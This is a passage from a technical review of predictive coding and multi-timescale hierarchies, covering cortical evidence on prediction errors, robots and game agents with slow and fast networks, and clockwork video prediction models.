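One defence is that animals watching passively might give errors in the sensory cortex a low weight, whereas Wacongne and colleagues had told their listeners to attend. In most versions of the theory, the brain multiplies each error by its estimated precision, or reliability, and attention raises this weight. Hou, Pizzuti and colleagues (2026), in *The primate claustrum as a hub for precision weighting of prediction errors*, suggest that loops through the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex, set these weights, but they acknowledge crucial gaps in the evidence.

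Gabhart and colleagues reply that attention changes responses in the early visual areas by only about 5–23%, too little to produce a strong response where there was none. Westerberg and colleagues add that precision is always above zero, so low precision should shrink an error but not remove it. But a weak enough error would be undetectable in a noisy recording, and neither group varied attention, so this defence has not been ruled out.

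Other recordings find effects of expectation in early sensory areas. Tang, Kheradpezhouh and colleagues (2023) showed mice gratings that rotated predictably but occasionally jumped to an unexpected angle, and neurons in V1 responded more strongly to the jumps. Gabhart and colleagues themselves cite a study in which suppressing the input from the prefrontal cortex abolished mouse V1's extra response to a deviant pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the anaesthesia results. Deviants of this kind also change the stimulus, so some of the effect could still be adaptation. Westerberg and colleagues concede that they studied only cases where an expected change didn't happen, and that sensory areas may encode other kinds of expectation.

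There is also evidence that downward signals carry specific content. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* describes an fMRI experiment in which people saw notched discs arranged so that a triangle seemed to lie across them. The deep layers of V1 were more active where the illusory triangle appeared, although nothing was on the screen there. Predictive coding usually places its estimates in the deep layers. However, this expectation was spatial and involved no slowly changing cause.

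Heilbron and de Lange (2026), in *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex*, also study prediction across space. They use natural scenes because, they argue, most evidence for prediction comes from simple, highly predictable stimuli that may encourage it. Repeated tones and gratings may therefore make the brain look more predictive than it normally is. But because these stimuli follow unnatural rules, they might equally fail to engage the predictions that the visual cortex makes about ordinary scenes.

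Several researchers have proposed that the cortex makes predictions without dedicated error cells. *Prediction mismatch responses arise as corrections of a predictive spiking code* (van Driel, Rudelt and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose spikes predict the coming signal. Correcting a wrong prediction takes extra spikes, so a burst follows any surprise even though no cell computes an error. Gabhart and colleagues propose "predictive routing", in which higher areas use slow rhythms to suppress the neurons that would respond to an expected input. A surprising input produces more firing because the neurons that respond to it have not been suppressed.

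Accounts differ on where the error cells should be. Friston and Kiebel put them in the superficial layers, while Parr and Friston, writing about inference over discrete states, put them in layer 4. In the mouse recordings, the weak response to the unexpected x appeared outside layer 4 and was absent on average from the superficial cells that project upwards, so it supports neither placement. Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif*, examined how putative error neurons in layer 2/3 and estimate neurons in layer 5 influence one another. The journal's assessment describes difficulties for both hierarchical and non-hierarchical versions of the theory.

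Adaptation and prediction can also be compatible. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review by researchers from dozens of institutions, lists adaptation among the basic operations from which the sensory cortex builds predictive processing. A neuron that adapts embodies a crude expectation that the present will continue, but it does so within one area, without the guidance from a slower level that matters for the 2008 proposal.

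At present, it seems most likely that the frontal lobe forms genuine predictions about sequences, but that these reach early sensory neurons weakly or not at all. Gabhart and colleagues offer an explanation based on the gradient of timescales. Neurons in early sensory areas integrate over short periods, so they are poorly suited to receive a prediction about a sequence lasting several seconds. These predictions would then go only to areas slow enough to use them, such as high-level visual areas. This hierarchy is more modest than the one in the bird simulation, where the slow level guided the sound-producing level moment by moment.

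### What a decisive test would vary

An experiment should vary the length of the rule while keeping the final stimulus the same. An animal could learn that a pattern depends on the one before it, on a sequence five seconds long, or on a context that lasts a minute. If slow levels predict fast ones, the first error should appear higher in the hierarchy as the rule gets longer. Adaptation would not cause this shift if the recent history of the final stimulus is matched, as in the control blocks of Westerberg and colleagues.

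Experiments need to vary attention independently. Making the rule relevant to a reward in some blocks but not others would show whether passive viewing explains the sensory cortex's lack of response. Gabhart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether species differ in where they represent predictions.

The test also needs to interrupt the downward signal. Experimenters could cool or silence a higher area after the animal has learned the rule, while recording spikes and pooled signals from every layer of the area below. If the higher area sends specific predictions, silencing it should remove the difference between the lower area's responses to expected and unexpected stimuli. If it only turns those responses up or down, silencing it should change them both in the same proportion.

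Finally, the experiment should omit some of the expected stimuli and test whether spikes in the lower area identify the missing one. Adaptation and changes in gain would do little to explain such a signal. If the missing stimulus can be decoded from prefrontal neurons but never from sensory ones, even when the animal is attending and the rule is short, then the cortex has slow levels that anticipate events without predicting the activity of the fast levels below them.

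## A humanoid robot with fast and slow neurons

In the same year as the bird simulation, Yamashita and Tani gave a robot a network of fast and slow units and tested whether the difference in speed mattered. They started from the unresolved question of how a brain divides continuous movement into reusable pieces, called motor primitives, and combines them in new orders. For example, someone drinking coffee reaches for the cup, grasps it and lifts it to their mouth, and can use the same reach and grasp to clear the table.

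Earlier models often gave each primitive its own module and added a higher module that chose which one to switch on. Yamashita and Tani saw a conflict in this design. One module should handle slightly different versions of a movement, such as reaches to the left and right, but clean switching requires different movements to go to different modules. When movements overlap, the modules compete for them during training, so adding modules does not reliably add primitives. Yamashita and Tani instead used a single network and let it divide up the work during training.

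### Predicting the next posture

The robot was a Sony humanoid about 50 centimetres tall, standing in front of a workbench with a nine-centimetre cube on it. Every 150 milliseconds, the network received the angles of the robot's eight arm joints and two numbers for the direction of its head. The head automatically followed a red mark on the cube, so its direction indicated where the cube was. The network then predicted the values of these ten numbers at the next step. A standard motor controller moved the arms to the predicted angles, so the prediction served as the command, much as Kiebel and colleagues had proposed for the motor cortex.

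The network has 180 units, of which 100 carry input and output, 60 are fast (τ = 5) and 20 are slow (τ = 70). At 150 milliseconds per step, these time constants come to 0.75 and 10.5 seconds. Almost every unit connects to every other, but the input units have no direct connections to the slow units, so information about the arms or the cube reaches the slow units only through the fast units.

Yamashita and Tani taught the robot five behaviours, all of which began and ended in the same home posture. The robot lifted the cube up and down three times, moved it left and right three times, moved it backward and forward three times, touched it with one hand, or clapped three times. They selected a behaviour by setting the slow units to a starting state specific to that behaviour, which was the same wherever the cube lay. The remaining units started from the same state for all five behaviours.

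For training, an experimenter guided the robot's hands through each behaviour and recorded the joint angles and the cube's position. Every behaviour except clapping was demonstrated with the cube in five positions. The network then generated sequences mainly from its own predictions while the robot stood still. A learning procedure called backpropagation through time traced each error back through the earlier steps and adjusted the connections that had contributed to it.

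Yamashita and Tani trained five copies of the network, each starting from different random connections, and tested each on the real robot in 21 cases (four behaviours in five positions, plus clapping). Four copies succeeded every time. The fifth scored 95.24%, which matches one failure in 21, and the mean was 99.05%.

### Fast units for movements, slow units for their order

The fast units repeated a similar pattern each of the three times the robot lifted the cube. The slow units changed gradually without repeating, and their changes seemed to trigger the switch from lifting to returning to the home position. The robot's posture is much the same after the first lift as after the third, so the network needs some longer-lasting memory to stop at the right time.

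Yamashita and Tani then plotted the activity of each group in two dimensions. In the fast units, each behaviour had a characteristic path that shifted with the cube's position. The path in the slow units hardly changed when the cube moved. The fast units therefore represented the movements, adjusted to where the cube was, and the slow units represented the order of the movements.

Yamashita and Tani explain this division by what each group can predict. Within a movement, the recent past predicts the next moment well. At a branching point, such as the end of a lift, the right continuation depends on a goal set many steps earlier, which the fast units no longer hold. The resulting errors lead the slow units to preserve the goal and select the branch. The network thus divides continuous movement at the points where short memory fails to predict what comes next.

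If the slow units only arrange movements, the network should learn a new order without relearning the movements. Yamashita and Tani froze every connection except those between the slow and fast units, and trained the network on two longer sequences. One combined lifting with moving left and right, and the other combined moving backward and forward with touching. The robot performed both perfectly across cube positions, and the fast units' patterns for each movement were almost the same as before. The network still needed training on each new sequence, so the experiment does not show that it could combine movements on request.

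### How much slower the slow units must be

Yamashita and Tani next kept the fast units at τ = 5 and varied τ for the slow units, training five networks at each setting. The learning error on the five behaviours was significantly higher at slow-to-fast ratios of 1 (equal speeds) and 2 than at the standard ratio of 14. On the new sequences, the error was also significantly higher at a ratio of 1, and the gap looked much larger than on the original behaviours. Networks with ratios above 5 did well.

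They suggest that the threshold may reflect the structure of the task, since a whole behaviour lasted about five times as long as one of its movements. The slow units have to carry the goal through the whole behaviour, whereas the fast units only carry the state of one movement, so their speeds would need to differ by about the same factor. They did not test this explanation. Doubling the number of movements in each behaviour would be a simple test, since the threshold should then rise to about 10.

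This kind of ablation is needed to support the design claim, and the bird simulation did not include one. The two groups kept the same sizes, connections and training, and only the speed changed. The result is good evidence that this network benefits from its slow units, but it concerns learning error, and Yamashita and Tani do not report how often the robot failed at the lower ratios.

The ablation is weaker evidence that separating timescales is the only way to get the benefit. When both groups have τ = 5, no units naturally retain a goal, and training also becomes harder. An error signal passing back through a unit's own memory shrinks at the same rate as the unit's activity fades, so after 50 steps about one part in 70,000 remains in a fast unit, compared with nearly half in a slow unit. Yamashita and Tani acknowledge that the large time constant may have helped learning in this way.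 The ablation therefore shows that the network needed long memory, but units with a fixed slow speed are only one way to provide it. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, introduced in 1997, have gates that learn when to keep information and when to replace it. A comparison with an LSTM of the same size would have shown whether the hand-set speeds offered any further benefit.

Two other design choices may have encouraged the division of labour. Yamashita and Tani gave the goal only to the slow units, and they did not connect those units directly to the input. Both choices were still in place when the ratio was 1, so they were not enough on their own. The experiment does not show whether different speeds would be enough without them.

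The system was also small. It learned a handful of behaviours in surroundings that barely changed, and Yamashita and Tani chose the time constants by hand. Because the network was deterministic, it could not represent uncertainty about what would happen next. It predicted its input but, unlike the listening bird, did not use its errors to improve its estimate of the goal while the robot was moving.

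Yamashita and Tani drew a general lesson from anatomy and did not intend to match parts of the model to parts of the brain. The motor areas of the cortex seem to divide their work hierarchically, from sequences down to muscle forces, but they connect with each other in both directions, and most of them project directly to the spinal cord. Differences in speed between neurons could produce a functional hierarchy even where the wiring does not clearly show one.

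### A slow level that makes unpredictable choices

Namikawa, Nishimoto and Tani (2011), in *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, used a network whose neurons ran at three speeds to study actions that vary from one occasion to the next. An assistant guided the robot's hands to move a cube between three positions, choosing the next position at random each time. The network had no source of randomness, but after training it produced varied sequences of moves, including some that were not in the training data. When restarted from a learned starting state, the robot repeated the training sequence for about seven moves on average and then departed from it.

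The network did this through chaos, in which tiny differences between two states grow until they lead to different outcomes. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how fast these differences grow, and a positive value indicates chaos. When the top level was much slower than the others, it was chaotic in 94 of 100 trained networks, while the middle level was generally not. When the top level was faster, the chaos was spread over the whole network. Unlike the simulated bird's slow level, which was chaotic by design, this network became chaotic by learning from random choices.

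Namikawa and colleagues varied the speed of the top level. This made no particular difference when the network ran on its own predictions, but the real robot dropped the cube less often when the top level was slow. They then removed the top level. If it had been very slow, the remaining levels could still produce each move correctly but lost much of their ability to combine moves. If it had been faster, the individual moves broke down as well. Separating the timescales therefore kept the part of this network that chose moves from disturbing the part that made them.

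The effect on learning had been more basic in 2008, perhaps because the lowest level was designed differently. Namikawa and colleagues built this level from separate modules with gates, which Yamashita and Tani had wanted to avoid, and trained these modules before the levels above them. The slower levels therefore only had to learn when to use each movement, not discover the movements themselves.

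Namikawa and colleagues also liken the slow level to the prefrontal cortex, the middle level to the supplementary motor area and the fast level to the primary motor cortex. In support, they cite brain scans in which prefrontal activity predicted which button a person would choose, up to seven seconds before the person was aware of deciding. Such slow build-up of activity fits a slow level, but it does not show that the prefrontal cortex generates choices through chaos, an idea they present as speculation.

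### Adding uncertainty

A deterministic network can only imitate chance. Ahmadi and Tani (2018), in *A Novel Predictive-Coding-Inspired Variational RNN Model for Online Prediction and Recognition*, added random units to every layer of the 2008 design. At each step, a layer's previous state sets a prior for its random units, in the form of a mean and a spread. Training then minimises a version of free energy:

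F_w = −⟨ln p(y | x)⟩ + w · D[q(x) ‖ p(x)]

The left term is large when the network predicts the data badly. The right term measures how far the posterior q has moved from the prior p, and the meta-prior w sets the weight of this term. With w = 1, the formula gives ordinary free energy.

Observations affect this network only through prediction errors, never as input. At each step, the network goes back over a window of recent moments, revises its internal states until they explain what happened, and predicts onward from there. This is inference in the same sense as for the listening bird. But Ahmadi and Tani say the network is not a model of the brain, because it sends each error through the whole hierarchy and back through time, whereas predictive coding passes errors from one level to the next.

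They trained it on strings of symbols in which every third symbol was random. With a large w, the network memorised the training strings and became chaotic. With a very small w, its output was noisy and broke even the fixed rules. An intermediate w best reproduced the true probabilities. The network had a single layer, and the results were similar when they removed the leak that makes units slow. The benefit of a well-chosen w therefore does not depend on slow levels.

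A second experiment did involve a hierarchy. The data were continuous drawings of circles, figures of eight and triangles, in an order that was partly random. The main network had three layers, with τ = 2, 4 and 8. Ahmadi and Tani compared it with two networks that lacked the slowest layer and counted how often each correctly predicted the next shapes in 32 test sequences:

| Network | Next shape | Next two shapes | Next three shapes |
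|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | 100% | 84% | 59% |
| Two layers, same total number of units | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Two layers, slowest layer removed | 91% | 75% | 47% |

All three were about equally good at predicting the pen's exact position over the next few steps. The third layer's advantage grew with the number of shapes ahead, as expected if the layer tracked their order. But the difference between 59% and 50% is three sequences out of 32, too small to rely on. The comparison also removes a whole layer, like the lesion test on the bird, so it can't separate the effect of slowness from the effect of depth.

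In the last experiment, two small humanoid robots stood face to face, and one had to imitate the other's movements after seeing only the positions of its hands. Ahmadi and Tani's network, with time constants of 2, 10 and 50, had about 40% of the error of a standard probabilistic network when predicting one step ahead, and half the error at five steps. The standard network had the same fast and slow layers, so the improvement came from the way their network inferred its states. The revisions took about 205 milliseconds per step, which was too slow for live imitation, so Ahmadi and Tani ran the test on recorded movements.

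### Robots that follow sentences

Tani's group, by then at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, later studied how robots could learn language and action together. In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) placed a layer of the 2018 type above LSTM networks for vision and joint angles. They trained the model on recordings of a robot arm grasping, moving and stacking coloured blocks, with a short sentence paired with each recording. The full set had 40 verb-object combinations.

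When given a sentence it had not seen in training, the network planned the movement and predicted what the camera would see. Its plans for new combinations of words improved as the vocabulary grew, but were poor when training covered only 40% of the combinations. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared these plans with recordings but did not run them on the arm. Each plan took several minutes to compute. Errors rose when they removed either visual attention or working memory. They did not vary the speed of any layer.

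In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained a simulated robot that resembled a small truck crane. It learned by trial and error to follow commands such as "push red cube", with one reward for success and another for actions that taught it something new about its surroundings. After training on 60 of 180 possible sentences, it carried out 85.1% of the other 120 correctly. Without the curiosity reward, it reached 41% in the same time and 80.8% after twice as much training. With a set of 48 sentences, success on new ones fell to 29%.

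In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026), a humanoid robot learns through physical teaching to pick up a cylinder and put it back in its place. When a human tutor intervenes, the robot uses free energy to adjust its behaviour in real time.

The crane robot did well with one recurrent state and no division into slow and fast units. Its task required less memory than the 2008 robot's, because the command was repeated at every step and each attempt lasted at most 30 steps. In the 2008 experiment, the goal was present only in the starting state of the slow units, and the network had to retain it throughout the behaviour. Giving the crane robot the command only once, at the start, would show whether slow units still help a robot that has learned language.

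## A game-playing agent with a slow and a fast network

The humanoid robot learned from demonstrations and received its goal as a starting state. An agent that learns from rewards has to discover what is worth remembering. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained such an agent in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), and *Science* published the work in 2019.

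The agent plays capture the flag in a modified version of the shooter game Quake III Arena. Each team of two has a base with a flag. Players score by carrying the opponents' flag to their own base while their flag is safe there. They can also tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. Each game lasts five minutes and takes place on a randomly generated map. The agent sees only its own first-person view, as an image of 84 × 84 pixels 15 times a second, and responds with one of 540 combinations of movements. It can't see behind walls, so it needs to remember where it has been and what it saw there.

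### How the slow network guides the fast one

The agent has two LSTM networks. The fast one updates at every step, while the slow one updates every k steps and keeps its state unchanged in between. The interval k is between 5 and 20 steps, or roughly a third of a second to 1.3 seconds.

The slow network's state z determines a prior for a set of hidden variables x, in the form of a mean and a spread for each. The fast network receives this prior along with the current image and the agent's last action and reward, and from these it computes a posterior for x. The agent draws a value of x from the posterior and uses it to choose an action. Leaving out some smaller terms, training maximises

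⟨R⟩ − w · D[q(xₜ) ‖ p(xₜ | zₜ)]

where R is the future reward, q is the fast network's posterior, p is the slow network's prior and w sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty D is small when the posterior stays close to the prior and grows quickly as it moves away. If the two have the same spread σ, each variable contributes the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². With a spread of 1, moving the mean by 0.5 adds 0.125 to D, and moving it by 2 adds 2. A large departure from the prior is worthwhile only if it brings enough extra reward. The prior stays the same for k steps, until the next slow update, so the penalty also favours consistent behaviour over those steps.

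The penalty also trains the slow network by moving its prior closer to the fast network's later posteriors. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the slow network as predicting how x will evolve over the next k steps, and they call the gap between the two distributions the agent's "surprise".

### What the agent predicts

Like the model in the first section, this one has two levels of hidden states, with the slow state setting the prior for the fast one. The training formula also resembles a negative free energy with a weighted penalty, like the one Ahmadi and Tani used, but reward replaces the term for how well the model explains the data. Jaderberg and colleagues base this on treating reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. The agent looks for hidden states that lead to high reward, whereas the simulated bird looked for hidden states that made the song likely.

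Besides x, the agent learns to predict its future reward, including whether a short sequence of images leads to a reward, and it learns how its actions can change the pixels on the screen. It is not trained to predict the next image, so running the model forwards would produce behaviour but no pictures of the game, unlike learned world models that generate images.

The slow network differs from predictive coding in two more ways. It calculates its state directly from its inputs, so it has no posterior of its own to revise, and it receives the fast network's whole state instead of only the prediction errors. Jaderberg and colleagues say that the two timescales are "reminiscent" of the primate cortex, but they do not test the comparison.

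### Results against people

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games, using two other innovations, population training and learned rewards. In population training, the agents played with and against one another, and weaker agents copied the networks and settings of stronger ones, then tried small changes. For the learned rewards, each agent had its own weights for 13 game events, such as picking up a flag, and these weights evolved to make winning more likely. The interval k evolved in the same way.

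They then ran a tournament with 40 people experienced in such games. The news site Synced (2019) gives the agents' Elo rating as 1600, compared with 1300 for strong human players and 1050 for average ones. Elo ratings predict the chance of winning, and a team's rating here is the sum of its players' ratings, so two agents would be expected to beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. After six hours of practice, two professional games testers could win consistently on one fixed map by studying the routes the agents preferred, but they won only 25% of games on random maps.

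Some of the agents' advantage came from speed and accuracy. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48% for humans. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) therefore trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them.

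### What the slow network contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained simplified agents to find out which parts of the system mattered. An agent that played against copies of itself and received only the final result as a reward learned nothing. When it was rewarded with Quake's standard points, it improved but stayed below the level of strong human players.

They also tested the agents on a simpler game, in which two copies of the same agent fetched flags without opponents. Each agent below has everything in the row above it, except where one kind of reward or network replaces another:

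| Agent | What is new | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Quake's standard points as reward | 9 |
| Population training | Many different partners and opponents | 14 |
| Full agent without the temporal hierarchy | Learned rewards | 23 |
| Full agent | Slow and fast networks | 37 |

The last step, adding the slow network, brought 14 more flags, half of the total gain of 28. The difference between the agents with and without it was also 14 flags when they trained both only on fetching (44 against 30). They did not try the slow network without learned rewards, so its share of the gain might have been different if they had added it earlier. The full agent also waited in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, a common human tactic that they did not observe in agents without the hierarchy.

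The 14 flags can't be attributed to the difference in speed alone. The reduced agent had one ordinary LSTM, so it lost the slow network, the prior and the penalty together. It apparently also lost an external memory that both networks in the full agent could read from and write to. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report matching the two agents' parameters or compute. They also did not test a version in which both networks updated at every step, since k never fell below 5.

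### A closer comparison in 2020

Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2018 agent, kept its training setup and changed only the recurrent networks (*Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). Their slow network usually updated every 16 steps. At the same interval, they reset the fast networks' states to zero, so the agent could use older information only if that information had passed through the slow network.

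They ran three fast networks with shared weights:

- The reaction network receives both the current image and the slow network's output, and chooses the actions.
- The perception network sees recent images but has no access to long-term memory. It sends its summary to the slow network.
- The prediction network has the slow network's output and the agent's latest action and reward, but no images.

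An additional training term penalises the three for producing different actions. The agent thus learns to choose actions that it could have predicted from either recent images or long-term memory. As in 2018, the agent predicts its own behaviour, not what it will see.

An agent with a single LSTM won 50% of games against the game's built-in bots at the second-highest skill level. An agent with slow and fast networks but no penalty for disagreement between them won 62%, and adding the penalty raised this to nearly 90%. The two-speed structure therefore helped a little by itself and much more with a training signal that used it. The signal did not help a single LSTM. In a separate maze task, training a single-LSTM agent to predict its later actions from memory did not improve its learning.

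The new agent had twice as many recurrent parameters as the single LSTM, but Stooke and colleagues found that doubling the single LSTM's parameters made no difference. This controls for size better than the 2018 comparison did. It does not equalise computation, because the agent still runs several fast networks, even though sharing weights reduces the number of parameters.

The gains were concentrated in tasks that needed memory, as the design claim predicts. In one task, the agent saw an object and later had to choose a different one. The new agent scored 65 on it, compared with 35 for the single LSTM. In a laser-tag game that depended on quick reactions, the two agents scored the same.

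The exact speed of the slow network mattered less. In capture the flag, updating it every 8 or every 16 steps gave similar results. Stooke and colleagues tried intervals from 2 to 32 steps in a memory task. Many worked well, and those of 16 or more worked best. They did not test an interval of 1, at which the fast networks would reset at every step and only the slow network would retain any memory. Such an agent would be much like a single LSTM, so the single-LSTM agent is a rough substitute for the missing test.

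As with the humanoid robot, long memory could help learning even without prediction. Stooke and colleagues trained on segments of 100 steps, and an error signal passes through only about six slow updates to cross a segment.

*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which also trained agents with a penalty for departing from a learned prior, suggests that memory may matter more than having two levels. In a task that required visiting targets in order, agents learned faster when the prior had memory, whether it had one level or two. Two-level priors did better when agents transferred to a new task, but this may be because their lower level stayed fixed, which left fewer parameters to train.

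### Agents from 2025 and 2026

In *HRM-Agent*, Dang and Rawlinson (2025) trained a small network with a slow and a fast module to navigate mazes using only rewards. Both modules update many times before each move, so "slow" refers to steps of computation, not changes in the maze. The agent reached the goal in about 99% of episodes, even though doors opened and closed at random. It usually learned faster when it kept its internal state between moves instead of resetting it. This shows that the agent could reuse earlier computation, but Dang and Rawlinson did not vary the relative speed of the modules.

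Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, tested the difference in speed. The agent has a chain of three "cortical" cells, each a layer of leaky units. Their time constants start at 5, 30 and 100 and can change during training. The agent lives in a ring-shaped world, where it gains a point for eating food and loses five when a predator catches it. Most of the paper is about whether modules that monitor the agent's own state help it, and they gave no significant advantage over leaving them out.

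In a control experiment, Xie fixed all three time constants at 30. Over 20 training runs each, this agent averaged 0.87 pieces of food per death, compared with 0.75 for the agent with three different time constants. The difference is only about one standard error, so the experiment gives no evidence that different time constants helped.

The control experiment is also a weak test of whether different time constants could help. Each cell has a second memory, a moving average that fades over about 100 steps. The control agent kept it, so equalising the time constants did not remove slow memory. The agent also had little need for memory, because at every step it received the positions of the food and predators and the timing of a recurring danger zone. Xie built a harder world in which predators alternated between aggressive and passive phases, with a full cycle of 500 time units, but did not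 run the control there. Training in the control experiment lasted only 10,000 steps, compared with two billion for the capture-the-flag agents.

The three-speed agent predicts its next observation with its slowest cell, which replaces only about 1% of its state at each step. This is nearly the reverse of the 2008 proposal, in which the fastest level predicts sensory input and the slower levels guide that level.

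*Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports a clearer effect of mixed speeds, in a robot controller that learns from recorded task data rather than rewards. When its memory used one shared time constant instead of several, success fell from 81.2% to 60.7% on one task and from 97.3% to 93.0% on another. Without the memory, the controller succeeded less than 4% of the time on both, so both tasks needed memory but only one depended heavily on having several speeds. These speeds were all within one memory, so the comparison does not show that a slow level above a fast one would help.

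## Video models whose upper levels update less often

A video prediction model takes the first frames of a clip and generates the rest, whereas the capture-the-flag agent predicted its own behaviour and never the next image. The simplest method is to generate one image at a time and feed each one back in to produce the next, but small errors then build up. In 2019, Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which predicts a sequence of compact hidden states and turns them into images without feeding the images back in. It still updates these states once per frame, so it has to preserve a fact such as the colour of a wall through hundreds of updates.

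In 2014 Jan Koutník and colleagues introduced the clockwork network, a recurrent network whose units are divided into groups that update at different rates. Saxena, Ba and Hafner (2021), in *Clockwork Variational Autoencoders*, combined this schedule with a hierarchy of hidden states like those of the RSSM.

### The clockwork schedule

The lowest level updates at every frame, and each higher level updates k times less often than the one below it, so level l updates once every k^(l−1) frames. With k = 4 and three levels, a 64-frame clip takes 64 updates at the first level, 16 at the second (at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on) and 4 at the third (at frames 1, 17, 33 and 49). That is 84 updates in total, compared with 192 if all three levels updated at every frame. Between updates, a level keeps its last state unchanged, unlike the leaky units of Yamashita and Tani's robot.

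If sˡ is the state of level l and Tₗ is the set of frames at which that level updates, the generative model is

p(y, s) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | s¹ₜ) · ∏ₗ ∏ₜ∈Tₗ p(sˡₜ | sˡₜ₋₁, sˡ⁺¹ₜ)

Only the lowest level produces images. Every other factor is a prior for one level's new state, given that level's previous state and the current state of the level above. With two levels, this is the model from the first section, except that a clock makes the upper state update less often.

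To infer the states, a network first reduces each frame to a list of features. A level that updates every 16 frames then adds up the features of the 16 frames in its interval and combines the sum with its previous state and the state of the level above to compute a posterior. Unlike in predictive coding, each level receives image features directly instead of errors from the level below, and the slow levels use later frames. The state that the top level holds at frame 1 already depends on frame 16, whereas the simulated bird revised its estimates as the sound arrived.

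Training maximises

⟨Σₜ ln p(yₜ | s¹ₜ)⟩ − Σₗ Σₜ∈Tₗ D[qˡₜ ‖ pˡₜ]

which is the negative of the variational free energy, here with a separate penalty D for every update of every level. The penalty works as a charge for the information that the level takes from the images.

This penalty pushes the model to store lasting information in its higher levels. Saxena and colleagues estimate that the identities of two handwritten digits take about 5 nats to store (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In a 72-frame clip with k = 6 and three levels, a bottom level that lost the digits every six frames (a rate invented for this example) would have to encode them 12 times, for a total penalty of 60 nats. The top level updates only twice, so its penalty for storing the digits would be at most 10 nats.

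### Predicting hundreds of frames

Saxena and colleagues tested the model on four kinds of video: players travelling through the game Minecraft, people performing actions such as walking or boxing, a camera moving through a maze, and two digits bouncing around the frame. They trained on clips of 100 frames. In the tests, each model was given 36 frames, the span of one top-level update at their usual setting of k = 6, and then predicted without further input. The longest test videos had 500 frames for Minecraft and 1,000 for the digits.

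They scored the predictions with four standard measures of image and video quality, ranked the five models on each measure for each kind of video, and averaged the ranks. The sizes in the table are for the smaller of two versions of each network:

| Model | Structure | Parameters | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwork model | Three levels at different speeds | 12 million | 2.25 |
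| Single-speed control | The same three levels, all updating at every frame | 12 million | 2.62 |
| RSSM | One level | 5 million | 2.75 |
| SVG | Feeds generated images back in | 13 million | 3.31 |
| VTA | Two levels, with learned update times | 3 million | 3.62 |

The design claim needs to be tested against the single-speed control, which differs from the clockwork model only in k. The clockwork model did better than the control on nine of the sixteen individual scores, worse on six and the same on one. In the mazes, the control was slightly better on all four measures. Saxena and colleagues write that the clockwork model matched or beat the RSSM on every dataset and measure, but in their own results the RSSM was clearly better on two of the four measures for the videos of people.

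These measures are poorly suited to long predictions, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge. If the predicted camera turns a corner slightly late, nearly every pixel is wrong, even if the rooms are right. In the conference version of the paper, they therefore added two tests of content. For the mazes, they checked whether the predicted camera stayed in one room, went into the hallway, or went through the hallway into a room. The clockwork model was far more accurate than VTA, which came second, and the control did no better than the remaining models. So the model with slow levels predicted the course of events much better than the single-speed control, even though the control had better image scores on the same videos.

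The second test checked whether the digits were still the same digits. The RSSM was the most accurate at first but fell behind after about 200 frames, while the clockwork model's accuracy stayed stable for all 1,000. The slow levels also saved computation. One hundred passes through the training data took 20 hours with the clockwork model and 31 hours with the control.

With the number of parameters held equal, larger values of k, from 2 up to 8, kept the predictions of bouncing digits accurate for longer. But with k = 8, each state of the top level covers 64 frames, so the level could change state only once in each 100-frame training clip. That is ideal for remembering the digits, because their identities never change. The result is good evidence that the top level works as a slow memory, but weaker evidence that it learned how slow things evolve, which the slow level of the simulated bird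 had to follow.

### What each level came to store

To find out what the top level stored, Saxena and colleagues gave the opening frames of a maze video to the lower two levels but not to the top level. The predicted video continued correctly from the camera's position and the nearby walls, but the wall and floor textures were random. The top level therefore normally stores the textures, which stay the same throughout a room. The lower two levels stored similar information to each other, so two levels might have been enough for this maze.

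The term D at each level is an upper limit on how much information that level takes from the video. In a three-level model of the bouncing digits, the limits were about 367, 45 and 6 nats per clip, and the top level's 6 nats is close to the 5 needed for the digits' identities. An added slow level can represent slow causes only if the video contains them, and in a four-level model the fourth level took in only 0.0001 nats.

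Saxena and colleagues also trained the model on digits that moved at speeds from 3% to 300% of the original. The faster the digits moved, the more information the lowest level took in and the less the upper levels did. Each level's update rate stayed fixed, and the information shifted between levels only because a separate version of the model was trained at each speed. Kiebel and colleagues had proposed a similar experiment for the brain.

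### Learning when to update

When levels update on a fixed schedule, the timing doesn't depend on what is happening in the video. With k = 6, the top level's update at frame 37 covers everything up to frame 72, so if the camera enters a new room at frame 50, one top-level state has to describe both rooms. Fountas and Zakharov (2022), in *Bayesian sense of time in biological and artificial brains*, argue that a model of this kind can't divide a video into events, because its update times are fixed in advance.

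*Variational Temporal Abstraction* (Kim, Ahn and Bengio, 2019) had already introduced a model that learns when to update its upper level, listed as VTA in the table above. It extends earlier work by Junyoung Chung and colleagues, whose network could find boundaries in a sequence but could not represent uncertainty. At each frame, the model uses the lower state to compute the probability that the current segment ends there. If the segment continues, the model copies the upper state to the next frame; otherwise, it draws a new upper state and restarts the lower level from it. During training, a second network processes the whole clip and marks the likely boundaries, which the lower level learns to reproduce as it generates.

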